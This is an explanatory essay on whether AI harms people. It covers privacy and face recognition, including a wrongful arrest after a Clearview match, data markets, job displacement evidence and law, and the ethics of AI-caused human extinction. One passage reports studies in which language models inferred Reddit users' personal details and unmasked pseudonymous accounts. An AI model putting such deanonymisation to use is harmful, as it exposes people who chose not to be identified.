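In 2025, police in North Dakota ran the photograph on a bank fraudster's fake ID through Clearview's facial-recognition software, which returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, as a possible match. She spent nearly six months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She says she lost her home, her car and her belongings, and she is suing for $10 million. No court has ruled on her claims, and Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition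 lead seeks $10 million* notes that part of her detention also concerned earlier probation violations. The police share the blame, since they wrongly assumed that someone had also checked the bank's surveillance pictures with the software.

Citron and Solove argue that courts recognise lost money easily but often dismiss anxiety, loss of control and small harms spread over many people. US federal courts require a concrete injury. Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims* reports that the UK Supreme Court was due in October 2026 to consider whether modest distress from a data breach deserves compensation. Citron and Solove count a lack of control over one's data as an autonomy harm, so on their account even a copy of the data that nobody uses can be harmful. That helps plaintiffs, but it comes close to calling every wrong a harm, and an economist would still ask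 what the person has lost.

### Privacy as concealment

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in *The Right of Privacy* (1978) that people often want privacy in order to hide facts that others have good reason to know. He compared them to sellers who hide defects in their goods. Suppose two people each want to borrow $10,000, one with a 2% chance of defaulting and the other with a 10% chance. If the lender can't tell them apart and would recover nothing after a default, it has to charge each about $600 to cover its expected losses. The safer borrower pays $400 more than her risk justifies because the other can keep his history secret. By the same reasoning, a fraudster's anonymity costs his victims money. Posner did see some value in privacy, partly because people speak more frankly in private.

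More information can also make everyone worse off, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. If insurers could predict who will get an expensive disease, healthy people would pay less, but sick people could not afford cover. Before learning which group they were in, everyone would have preferred to share the risk.

*The Economics of Privacy* (2016), a survey of the field by Alessandro Acquisti, Curtis Taylor and Liad Wagman, finds that protecting privacy can raise or lower welfare, depending on the situation. In October 2026, for example, General Motors agreed to pay $220 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by 36 state attorneys general. They alleged that GM had sold drivers' data without their consent and that some insurers had used it to set premiums. Posner might welcome more accurate premiums. But monitoring can make people drive more carefully only if they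 know about it, and GM's app allegedly told more than 370,000 drivers, wrongly, that they were not enrolled (Dechert, 2026).

To add up such costs and benefits, economists need to know what privacy is worth to people, but the evidence is inconsistent. People tell researchers they care a great deal about privacy, then give their data away for very little. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein offered shoppers either a $10 anonymous gift card or a $12 card that linked their name to their purchases. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one. Many shoppers who already had the privacy therefore valued it at more than $2, while most who didn't have it valued it at less. The $1 in item (b) is uncertain for the same reason, because people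 might demand much more if the company had to ask first.

Stated and revealed values also diverge because surveys ask about privacy in general, while a shopper decides about one purchase and can't foresee where the data will end up. People may also accept little for their data because others have already revealed most of it.

### Ana and Ben sell their data

*Too Much Data* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar, builds a model of this last problem. A platform buys data from people whose characteristics are correlated, so each person's data also reveals something about the others. The lowest price a person will accept is

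price = *v* × (information revealed if they sell − information revealed if they don't),

where *v* is what it would cost them if the platform knew everything about them. The more other people have sold, the smaller the difference in brackets, and the lower the price.

Suppose the platform gains $100 from knowing everything about one person. Being fully known costs Ana $50 and Ben, who has an illness to hide, $200. If their data were unrelated, Ana would sell hers for $50, Ben would refuse to sell his, and the total gain would be $50. Now suppose they are siblings, and each one's data reveals 80% of what there is to know about the other.

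| | Neither sells | Only Ana sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's gain from information | $0 | $180 | $200 |
| Ana's loss of privacy | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Ben's loss of privacy | $0 | $160 | $200 |
| Total welfare | $0 | −$30 | −$50 |
| Price to Ana | – | $50 | $10 |
| Price to Ben | – | – | $40 |
| Platform's profit | $0 | $130 | $150 |

If Ben expects Ana to sell, he has only 20% of his privacy left to protect, so he accepts $40. Ana reasons the same way and accepts $10. The extra information about Ben is worth only $20 to the platform, but buying it lowers Ana's price by $40. Both consent, and together they end up $200 worse off while the platform makes $150.

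At these prices, Ana and Ben would both refuse if each expected the other to. But the platform could offer Ana the full $50, which she would accept whatever Ben did. Ben would then lose $160 without selling anything.

An economist can therefore condemn a market in which everyone consents. On the dignity account, it is harder to object if both siblings understood the deal, though one can object on Ben's behalf if only Ana sells. The economist's objection depends on Ben's loss being larger than the platform's gain. If the data helped doctors treat both siblings, the same correlation would be a benefit. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that a trusted intermediary could remove the part of each person's data that reveals information about others. They also find that competition between platforms need not solve the problem.

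Clearview doesn't pay anyone, but its database has a similar effect. El Espectador's *Clearview AI* points out that someone who keeps all their accounts private can still be identified from a group photograph a friend posted.

### What language models can infer

Language models make such correlations much easier to exploit, because they can guess a writer's characteristics from patterns in other people's text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 Reddit users' comments, and its first guess at details such as location, income and sex was right about 85% of the time. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues matched pseudonymous accounts to real people. Their best method found up to 68% of the true matches, but 10% of its answers were wrong, which matters if someone acts on a wrong match, as the police did with Lipps.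 Kimery's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (September 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on someone's background and associates.

People also tell chatbots a great deal directly. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the privacy policies of six large US developers in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' conversations by default. A user's consent doesn't cover other people, but when she asks about her father's dementia she reveals his health as well as her own worries, and an AI agent with access to her email can read what her friends wrote.

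Regulators have started to respond. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the UK regulator is consulting on a report about advertising in chatbots and by AI agents, which concludes that existing data protection duties apply, including to inferences about users. New York has gone further for children. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, companion chatbots there may not use a minor's health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. Neither measure deals with what a model can infer about people who never use it.

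### Who is watched?

Clearview's database covers a large part of the population, but the police search for some groups more often than others. Suppose the software returns one false match per 1,000 searches for each of two groups of equal size. If the police run 50,000 searches for suspects from one group and 10,000 from the other, there will be about 50 false leads in the first group and 10 in the second. Comparing error rates would show no gap, even though the first group has five times as many false leads per person.

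Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* quotes an estimate by Clare Garvie of the Policing Project that face matches have led to at least 16 known wrongful arrests. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that the people misidentified in the United States have been mostly Black. Sixteen cases are too few to measure a rate, and the true number could be much higher because some police officers avoid recording that they used the software.

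Accurate face recognition can also burden some groups more than others. In 2026, staff at the IRS, the US tax agency, used face recognition in investigations connected to immigration protests. The agency had bought a Clearview subscription that March, though Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal* found no record that its staff used Clearview for this. An immigrant who stays home for fear of such a search has lost something even if the software makes no mistakes, and a count of false arrests would not include that loss.

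### Crimes solved with everyone's photographs

Clearview AI says its software has helped to solve thousands of cases, including murders and crimes against children. The company's claim doesn't show how many of these cases the police would have solved anyway, but the benefits could easily be large enough to matter. In the invented list, the face database costs people $100 million. On the aggregate-welfare conception, if a life is valued at $10 million, the database would be worth having if it prevented eleven murders, even without people's consent.

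Someone who holds the dignity account can't accept this offsetting, but need not oppose all police use of face recognition. European human-rights law lets a state interfere with privacy to prevent crime if a law authorises it and the interference is necessary and proportionate. Searching photographs of convicted offenders might pass that test where searching everyone's holiday pictures would not. An economist should make a similar comparison, because the benefit of Clearview's database is only the crimes it solves that a smaller one could not. If those crimes include the abuse of many children, the children's right to protection also counts in favour of the larger database.

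## Is losing a job to AI a harm?

In item (c) of the invented list, automation costs 1 million workers $60,000 each, or $60 billion in total, and saves customers $90 billion. Whether this is a harm depends on what happens to the $30 billion difference, how much weight each person's dollars get, and what employers and governments owe to people who lose their jobs.

### Could the winners pay?

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the usual test for such a change in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, and so counts as an improvement, if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. In (c), customers could pay the workers $60 billion, which would cover the workers' losses and leave $300 for each person in the country. Transferring money has a cost, because taxes discourage some work and agencies need staff, but (c) passes as long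 as getting a dollar to a worker costs customers less than $1.50.

A change can pass the test even if the winners never compensate the losers. The economist Amartya Sen objected that this makes the test either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do compensate the losers, nobody is worse off, and no one needs the test to approve of the change. If they don't, the fact that they could have is little comfort to a dismissed clerk.

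The traditional reply, which goes back to Hicks, is that if a country accepts every such change, nearly everyone will become richer over time, because people who lose from one change gain from others. That is plausible for small losses, but (c) saves each person only $900, so a dismissed worker would need the savings from about 67 changes of that size to recover her $60,000. Governments could routinely compensate people instead, but they often don't. The main US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade never covered automation, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

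### Weighting the dollars

If the displaced workers earn half as much as the customers who benefit, an economist who weights each dollar by the inverse of income gives a worker's dollar twice the weight of a customer's. The loss then becomes 120 against a gain of 90, so (c) counts as a harm instead of progress. Both the dollar figures and the weights are assumptions.

A more general formula is

weight on a loser's dollar = (winner's income ÷ loser's income)^η,

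where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Without weighting, η is 0, and with inverse-income weights it is 1. The sign flips at about 0.6. In 2023 the White House published guidance that suggested 1.4, which would raise the loss to 158, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

The result depends on the incomes as much as on η. With inverse-income weights, (c) is a harm only if the workers earn less than two-thirds of what the customers earn. That may be true of call-centre staff, but language models can also do some of the work of programmers and lawyers. If the displaced workers earn twice as much as the customers, their loss counts as only 30, and weighting strengthens the case for automation. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would probably agree. The calculation covers only one country, so it leaves out data workers abroad.

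### What displaced workers lose

The $60,000 figure is invented but plausible. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan compared long-serving workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms with similar workers who kept theirs. In the long term, the displaced workers lost an average of about 25% of their earnings a year. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) added up such losses over 20 years for American men who had spent at least three years with their employer. A man who lost his job in a mass layoff lost 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. For a man earning $50,000 a year, those losses would be $70,000 and $140,000 respectively.

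Some of these workers also died earlier. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among long-serving men in Pennsylvania were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10–15% higher 20 years later. If that difference lasted, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie found a shorter effect in Sweden, where men's death rate rose by 44% in the first four years after job loss but not afterwards, and women's did not rise.

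A loss of that size could reverse the result for (c) without any income weights. If a life is worth $10 million and a worker has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000, so one lost year for each of a million workers adds $250 billion to the cost. Because those years come late in life, an economist might discount them over 35 years. At 3% they still add $89 billion, which brings the total cost to $149 billion against savings of $90 billion. At 7% they add only $23 billion, and (c) just passes. It is hard to know how far these figures apply to AI, because office workers may find new jobs more easily than steelworkers did, unless AI reduces demand for their occupation everywhere at once.

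### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

So far, researchers have found little sign that AI is causing mass dismissals. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks, and divide them into fifths. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, employment at the firms in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

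Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89 young workers instead of 110). Older workers show no comparable gap. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than others, so the shortfall seems to come from employers hiring fewer of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly get AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

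Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that these facts don't show that AI caused the shortfall. They also compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and test whether other differences between the occupations explain the gap. The ranges below follow from their standard errors.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap for ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
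| Nothing else | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Working from home | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| Both of these and interest rates | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Controlling for education makes the most difference, and that difference is hard to interpret. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require degrees, so a slump in graduate hiring with some other cause could look like an effect of AI. But AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case controlling for education removes part of the real effect.

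### Remote work or AI?

Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examine 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they estimate the two effects separately, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimate them together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. One plausible reason is that novices are harder to train remotely.

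The Harvard economist David Deming also favours this explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he points out that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in remote-work occupations, but no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI.

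However, the 15-point gap in the table already accounts for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure. Remote work spread in 2020, so it also doesn't easily explain why the overall shortfall grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026. The two teams use different data and measure different things (the number of young employees and the junior share of hires), and neither result clearly refutes the other.

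Unemployment figures show less change. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the US government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that includes people who want a job but are not officially unemployed was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly either. This is compatible with the payroll results, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a café counts as employed.

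### Evidence from Europe

The closest match to the American result comes from Sweden. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) use monthly tax declarations covering every employee in the country to compare more and less exposed occupations within the same employer. By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to the rest, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3%.

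Swedish job advertisements as a whole fell mainly after April 2022, when the central bank began raising interest rates, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The additional fall in exposed occupations after the release occurred only in jobs that people can't do from home, which is the opposite of what the remote-work explanation predicts. But Lodefalk and colleagues don't observe which employers use AI, and the age groups were already on different trends before 2022. They also note that researchers in Finland used the same design and found no effect.

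Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, do observe who uses AI. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and they linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on pay or hours. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

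That is the best evidence against blaming AI, but the records end in December 2024, just before the largest Swedish declines. Comparing employers also misses the effects that one employer's use of AI has on others. If companies start using chatbots to translate their own documents, a translation agency may stop hiring juniors even if it doesn't use AI itself.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce hiring of both experienced and entry-level staff over the next two years, but entry-level staff more. In an experiment, Rost and Stephany asked some managers about extra work made up of standard tasks and others about extra work that needs judgement. Managers asked about work that needs judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. These are intentions,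 and managers may act differently when they have a vacancy to fill.

Employers in several countries seem to be hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, but nobody has established how much of this is due to AI. If AI is responsible, its main victims so far are people who were never hired. On the counterfactual account, they are worse off than they would have been without AI, though nobody can say which applicants would have got the jobs. The loss may also last for years. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less and took around ten years to catch up.

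### A right to work but not to a job

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises a right to work, which includes the opportunity to earn a living by work that a person freely chooses or accepts. The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 2005 that this right protects people from losing their jobs unfairly, but that it is not an unconditional right to obtain employment. States must also pursue full employment, and Article 9 adds a right to social security.

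The International Labour Organization's 1982 convention on dismissal is more specific. It requires employers to have a valid reason for dismissing someone, which can be the worker's conduct or ability or the needs of the business. If the reason is technological, the employer must consult the workers' representatives about ways to avoid or soften the dismissals. The United States has ratified neither treaty. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, although larger ones generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff.

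On the rights-based conception, (c) therefore has to be assessed worker by worker. If 250,000 of the million workers lost their jobs without the consultation or notice their employers owed them, those employers wronged them, however much customers saved. The other 750,000 may have lost just as much money without any breach of their rights. An economist would find that distinction arbitrary, but a lawyer can reply that an employer can always give notice and consult workers, and can't reasonably owe everyone a job for life.

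### Can an employer dismiss someone because AI is cheaper?

Chinese tribunals have considered this question directly. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes it impossible to perform. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company relied on this rule to dismiss a man who had collected map data by hand, after it automated the work. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not treat the change as outside its control and make him bear the consequences. In a case that became public in April 2026, a court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion about a quality supervisor. When AI took over his work, his employer offered him a different post at 40% less pay, and dismissed him when he refused.

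These decisions don't forbid automation. An employer can still retrain people, offer them a reasonable alternative or agree on a payment. In effect, the decisions make some of the winners compensate the losers, while the Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that they could. The economic objection is that employers who expect to pay when they automate a job may hire fewer people. That would hurt young applicants, who already have the most to worry about.

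California's law of September 2026 deals with dismissals that AI decides alone. It concerns how an employer reaches a decision, while the Chinese cases concern the reason for it. A rule against dismissal by AI alone would not protect 500 clerks whose manager decides to replace them with a chatbot, but it would help a delivery driver whose employer's software wrongly flags him for fraud and ends his contract.

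A decision to remove a worker can legally count as automated even if staff review it. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on the case of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated under EU data protection law. An economist would support human review if it prevented enough mistakes to justify the cost. On the rights-based conception, a worker has a claim to a hearing from someone who can change the decision, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than that person.

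Neither type of law helps a graduate whom nobody hires, because no employer owed her a job. Her claim is against the state, which has to pursue full employment and provide training and social security. This claim is weak in practice, since the covenant lets states fulfil these duties gradually and within their means.

### Status and purpose

People who lose their jobs also lose things that compensation may not replace. After the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the unemployed villagers began borrowing fewer library books, even though they had far more time to read. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although they were no busier than before. This suggests that much of their unhappiness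 came from the status of being unemployed, which retirement removes.

The aggregate-welfare conception can include all of this if it adds up well-being, but the dollar figures in (c) leave it out. Economists could ask workers how much money would make up for losing a job they valued, though workers who have never been unemployed may not know.

Loss of status fits the distributive conception better, because status depends on where people stand relative to one another. Kong's account of equal standing applies if unemployed people become a group that others look down on and officials push around. It also implies that the loss could shrink as unemployment spreads. If almost nobody had a job, unemployment would carry no more stigma than retirement does now. People might still miss having something useful to do, which would not show up in a comparison between groups.

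Rights protect a person's sense of purpose only indirectly. No employer has a duty to make anyone's life meaningful, but the UN committee regards work as essential to living in dignity. On that reading, a government that pays generous benefits but makes no effort to help people find work has met only part of its obligation.

Someone can also lose a sense of purpose without losing her job. In the Danish survey, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, some of which involved checking what the AI produced. A journalist who used to write articles and now corrects a chatbot's drafts may earn the same salary for the same hours. If she finds the work pointless, she is worse off, but she has no claim for unfair dismissal and her loss doesn't appear in the employment figures.

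## Who is harmed if AI causes human extinction?

If AI killed everyone, as might happen in item (d) of the invented list, everyone alive would die and the people who would have lived later would never exist. All three conceptions of harm can condemn the deaths, the distributive one through the priority view. They disagree about the loss of future people, which nobody would be there to suffer. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that many people think extinction would be a catastrophe but agree less about why.

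### Peace, 99% and 100%

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expects most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. If only deaths count, they are right. With 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. If a trillion people would otherwise live in that time, the second war also prevents them from existing.

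Whether the loss of humanity's future counts as a harm affects which AI risks should come first. For people alive today, an AI-designed virus that kills 99% of them is almost as bad as a hostile AI system that kills them all. Someone who also counts that loss would spend far more on preventing the second.

### Choices that change who is born

People in the distant future are hard to harm, even if they will exist. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a case in which someone does harm them. A technician is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands. The same people would have lived if he had checked it, so he has clearly made them worse off.

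Parfit then imagines a community that chooses a risky energy policy because it raises living standards for the next two centuries. The policy later causes a similar disaster, but by then it has also changed whom people marry and when they conceive. A child conceived a month later would have been a different child. (Parfit mentions a British miners' strike in 1974 that made television close down an hour early, which altered the timing of thousands of conceptions.) After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy. If the victims' lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for any of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

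A government that speeds up AI also affects who is born, because it changes people's jobs, incomes and marriages. If an automated power grid fails in 2250 and kills thousands, the victims will probably owe their existence to that government's choices, so on the counterfactual account the government didn't harm them.

Parfit denies that this removes the objection. He describes two medical programmes, each of which would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. One treats pregnant women, so the same children are born healthy. The other advises women to delay conception for two months, so different children are born. Only children who are disabled because the government cancelled the first programme can say that they would otherwise have been healthy. Parfit still judges the programmes equally worthwhile. In a later talk, he called this the No-Difference View and admitted that not everyone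 had accepted it.

In the medical case, the same number of people live either way, and we can prefer the healthier group. After extinction, there is no second group to compare, so we can count the people who are never born as a loss only if we also believe that a world is better for containing more good lives.

### The good of people and the good of a world

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, whereas on an impersonal view it can also be worse because the world contains less of value. The simplest impersonal view adds up all the well-being there will ever be, which makes extinction an enormous loss.

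Parfit accepted that the quantity of well-being matters but could not accept ranking outcomes by the simple sum. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion, while 2 trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of 2 trillion. Ranking by the sum makes the second world better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion.

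One way to avoid it is to cap the value that happiness can add in any period, while leaving the badness of wretched lives uncapped. Suppose the happiness of each group of 10 billion people adds 100 points, but all the groups in a century can add no more than 100 points between them. Each group also includes one person whose life is so bad that it subtracts 1 point, and these subtractions have no limit. If a thousand such groups live in the same century, the total is −900. If each has a century to itself, the total is 99,000. The lives are identical in both cases, so Parfit called this result the Absurd Conclusion and rejected it. In the book, he never found a theory that avoided all these problems.

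The philosopher Owen Clifton raises another difficulty in a paper that Queen's University summarises. A large enough dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet losing the utopia seems much worse. How bad it would be to lose the future therefore depends on what that future would have been like as well as on how many people it would have held.

### Can anyone wrong a person who never exists?

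In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) uses Scanlon's contractualism to assess four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong. It would stop millions of people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She accepts only the last two. She argues that a possible person can't object to a principle that leads us not to create her, because if we follow it, nobody exists to bear the burden.

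On this account, it matters how extinction comes about. Suppose people come to prefer AI companions and freely stop having children. The last generation might have a complaint if nobody was left to care for them, but the children they never had would not. By contrast, an AI system that killed everyone overnight, even painlessly, would wrong 8 billion people.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) consider several replies in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. One is that we can wrong someone without harming them, for instance by driving dangerously and missing them by luck, so perhaps we can also wrong someone who never exists. Finneron-Burns answers that a principle allowing dangerous driving affects positions that real people could occupy, such as a pedestrian's, but no real person could occupy the position of never existing.

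Other philosophers treat never existing as equal to a life that is neither good nor bad, so someone who would have had a good life is worse off for never existing. This view implies too much, because almost everything we do affects who is born, and so almost every principle would harm someone who could reject it.

Beard and Kaczmarek prefer the view in Parfit's last paper that existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. On this view, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less. They compare the case of a child who would live in agony, where her bad life is a reason not to create her even though she has no interests if we don't. They argue that a good life can likewise be a reason to create someone.

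The parallel is not exact, because creating the child in agony leaves someone with a complaint and not creating the happy child doesn't. Beard and Kaczmarek can reply that claims to exist may be weaker than the claims of existing people, which would also stop such claims from ruling out almost everything. But weak claims don't help their case much in a theory that doesn't add claims up. Preventing extinction barely changes the chance that any particular possible person will exist, since that also depends on countless meetings and conceptions. Curran's argument about tiny individual claims would therefore apply even more strongly to possible people than to people now alive.

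According to Beard and Kaczmarek, Johann Frick thinks extinction is wrong because of what it would mean for humanity as a whole, rather than for individuals. His view explains why it would be sad if everyone freely stopped having children, but it doesn't identify anyone they would wrong.

### Surgery for eight billion people

How much depends on who counts is clearest in a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, could cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

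(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. Bostrom therefore compares the launch to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

The threshold is only as reliable as its assumptions about medicine. The first two rows below are Bostrom's, and the other two apply his method to different assumptions.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
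|---|---|
| Everyone gets 1,400 years | 97% |
| Everyone gets 60 years | 33% |
| Everyone gets 1,400 years, but later years count for 3% less each year | 44% |
| One person in ten gets 1,400 years and the rest still get 40 | 77% on average, but 0% for the rest |

The last row is a problem for Bostrom's claim that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. He argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, but this supports an earlier launch only if they get the treatment. If nine people in ten don't get it, those people share the danger and gain no extra years. Bostrom leaves aside how countries would share the benefits.

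Waiting can also make a launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, existing people should wait about nine years, until the risk is 19%. After that, they would lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths by waiting than they would gain from the lower risk. People's interests also conflict. Someone with nine years left should want to launch immediately, while a child with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years, until the risk is 11%.

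If a trillion future people also count, everyone should wait much longer. At a risk of 19%, waiting another year lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points, which saves 19 billion future lives in expectation, while about 62 million people die. If we treat a death as equally bad as a future person never being born, waiting remains worthwhile for more than 60 years, until the risk has fallen to about 0.06%. This assumes that safety keeps improving at the same rate and that nothing else destroys humanity first. Bostrom expects progress to slow down, and he leaves the impersonal calculation for future work.

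Even for existing people, life expectancy can't be the only consideration. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of people killed. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people at random and give the others 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but on the rights-based conception it would be mass murder. The comparison with surgery has a similar weakness, because a patient decides for herself, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on 8 billion people, many of whom would refuse.

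Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any policy, but he suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads this as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The models do show that delay would also harm people, but their most striking numbers depend on a cure for ageing that doesn't yet exist.

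### Do unborn people have rights?

People who will exist will have rights, and we can act now in ways that breach those rights later. In Parfit's example, I leave a man-trap on my land and it maims a five-year-old ten years later. I am to blame, though the child did not exist when I set the trap. This answers part of a common objection to rights for future people, which is that a right needs a holder and future people don't exist yet.

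This also makes the non-identity problem easier to handle. A person can be wronged without being worse off, so the victims of the power-grid failure may have a claim against those who made it likely, even if the victims would never have existed without the same policy. A critic could answer that the victims would presumably have waived the claim in exchange for existing. But nobody can ask them, and they could be glad to be alive without consenting to a dangerous grid.

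Even if future generations have rights, it doesn't follow that anyone has a right to be born. Feinberg defended the rights of future generations in 1974, but he thought that if everyone freely chose to have no children, it would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights.

The two main international documents on future generations cover only those that will exist. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of legal experts adopted in 2023, hold that existing human rights law has no time limit. They define future generations as those that don't yet exist but will, and they recognise no duty to have children. The UN's Declaration on Future Generations (2024) has a similar definition and commits governments to protecting future generations' needs and interests, but it isn't legally binding. Under both, a disaster that leaves no survivors has no future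 victims, although one that leaves survivors could wrong their descendants for centuries. Lawyers who want to condemn extinction therefore have to rely mainly on the rights of the living.

### Do states already have to prevent it?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk. Their argument has three steps:

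- The right to life requires states to protect people from threats, as well as not to kill them.
- Under the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm.
- This is a general principle of international law, so states must take preventive action against AI even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is.

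In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that they can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. This is especially important for extinction, because nobody could bring a case afterwards.

The third step is weaker. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the precise content of the precautionary principle. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

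It is also unclear how much evidence the principle requires. Druzin and colleagues point out that experts generally agree the risk is not zero, but the same was true of the risk that a particle accelerator would create a black hole. They also cite better evidence, a 2022 survey in which over a third of language-technology researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That makes the threat reasonably foreseeable, even if nobody can say how probable it is.

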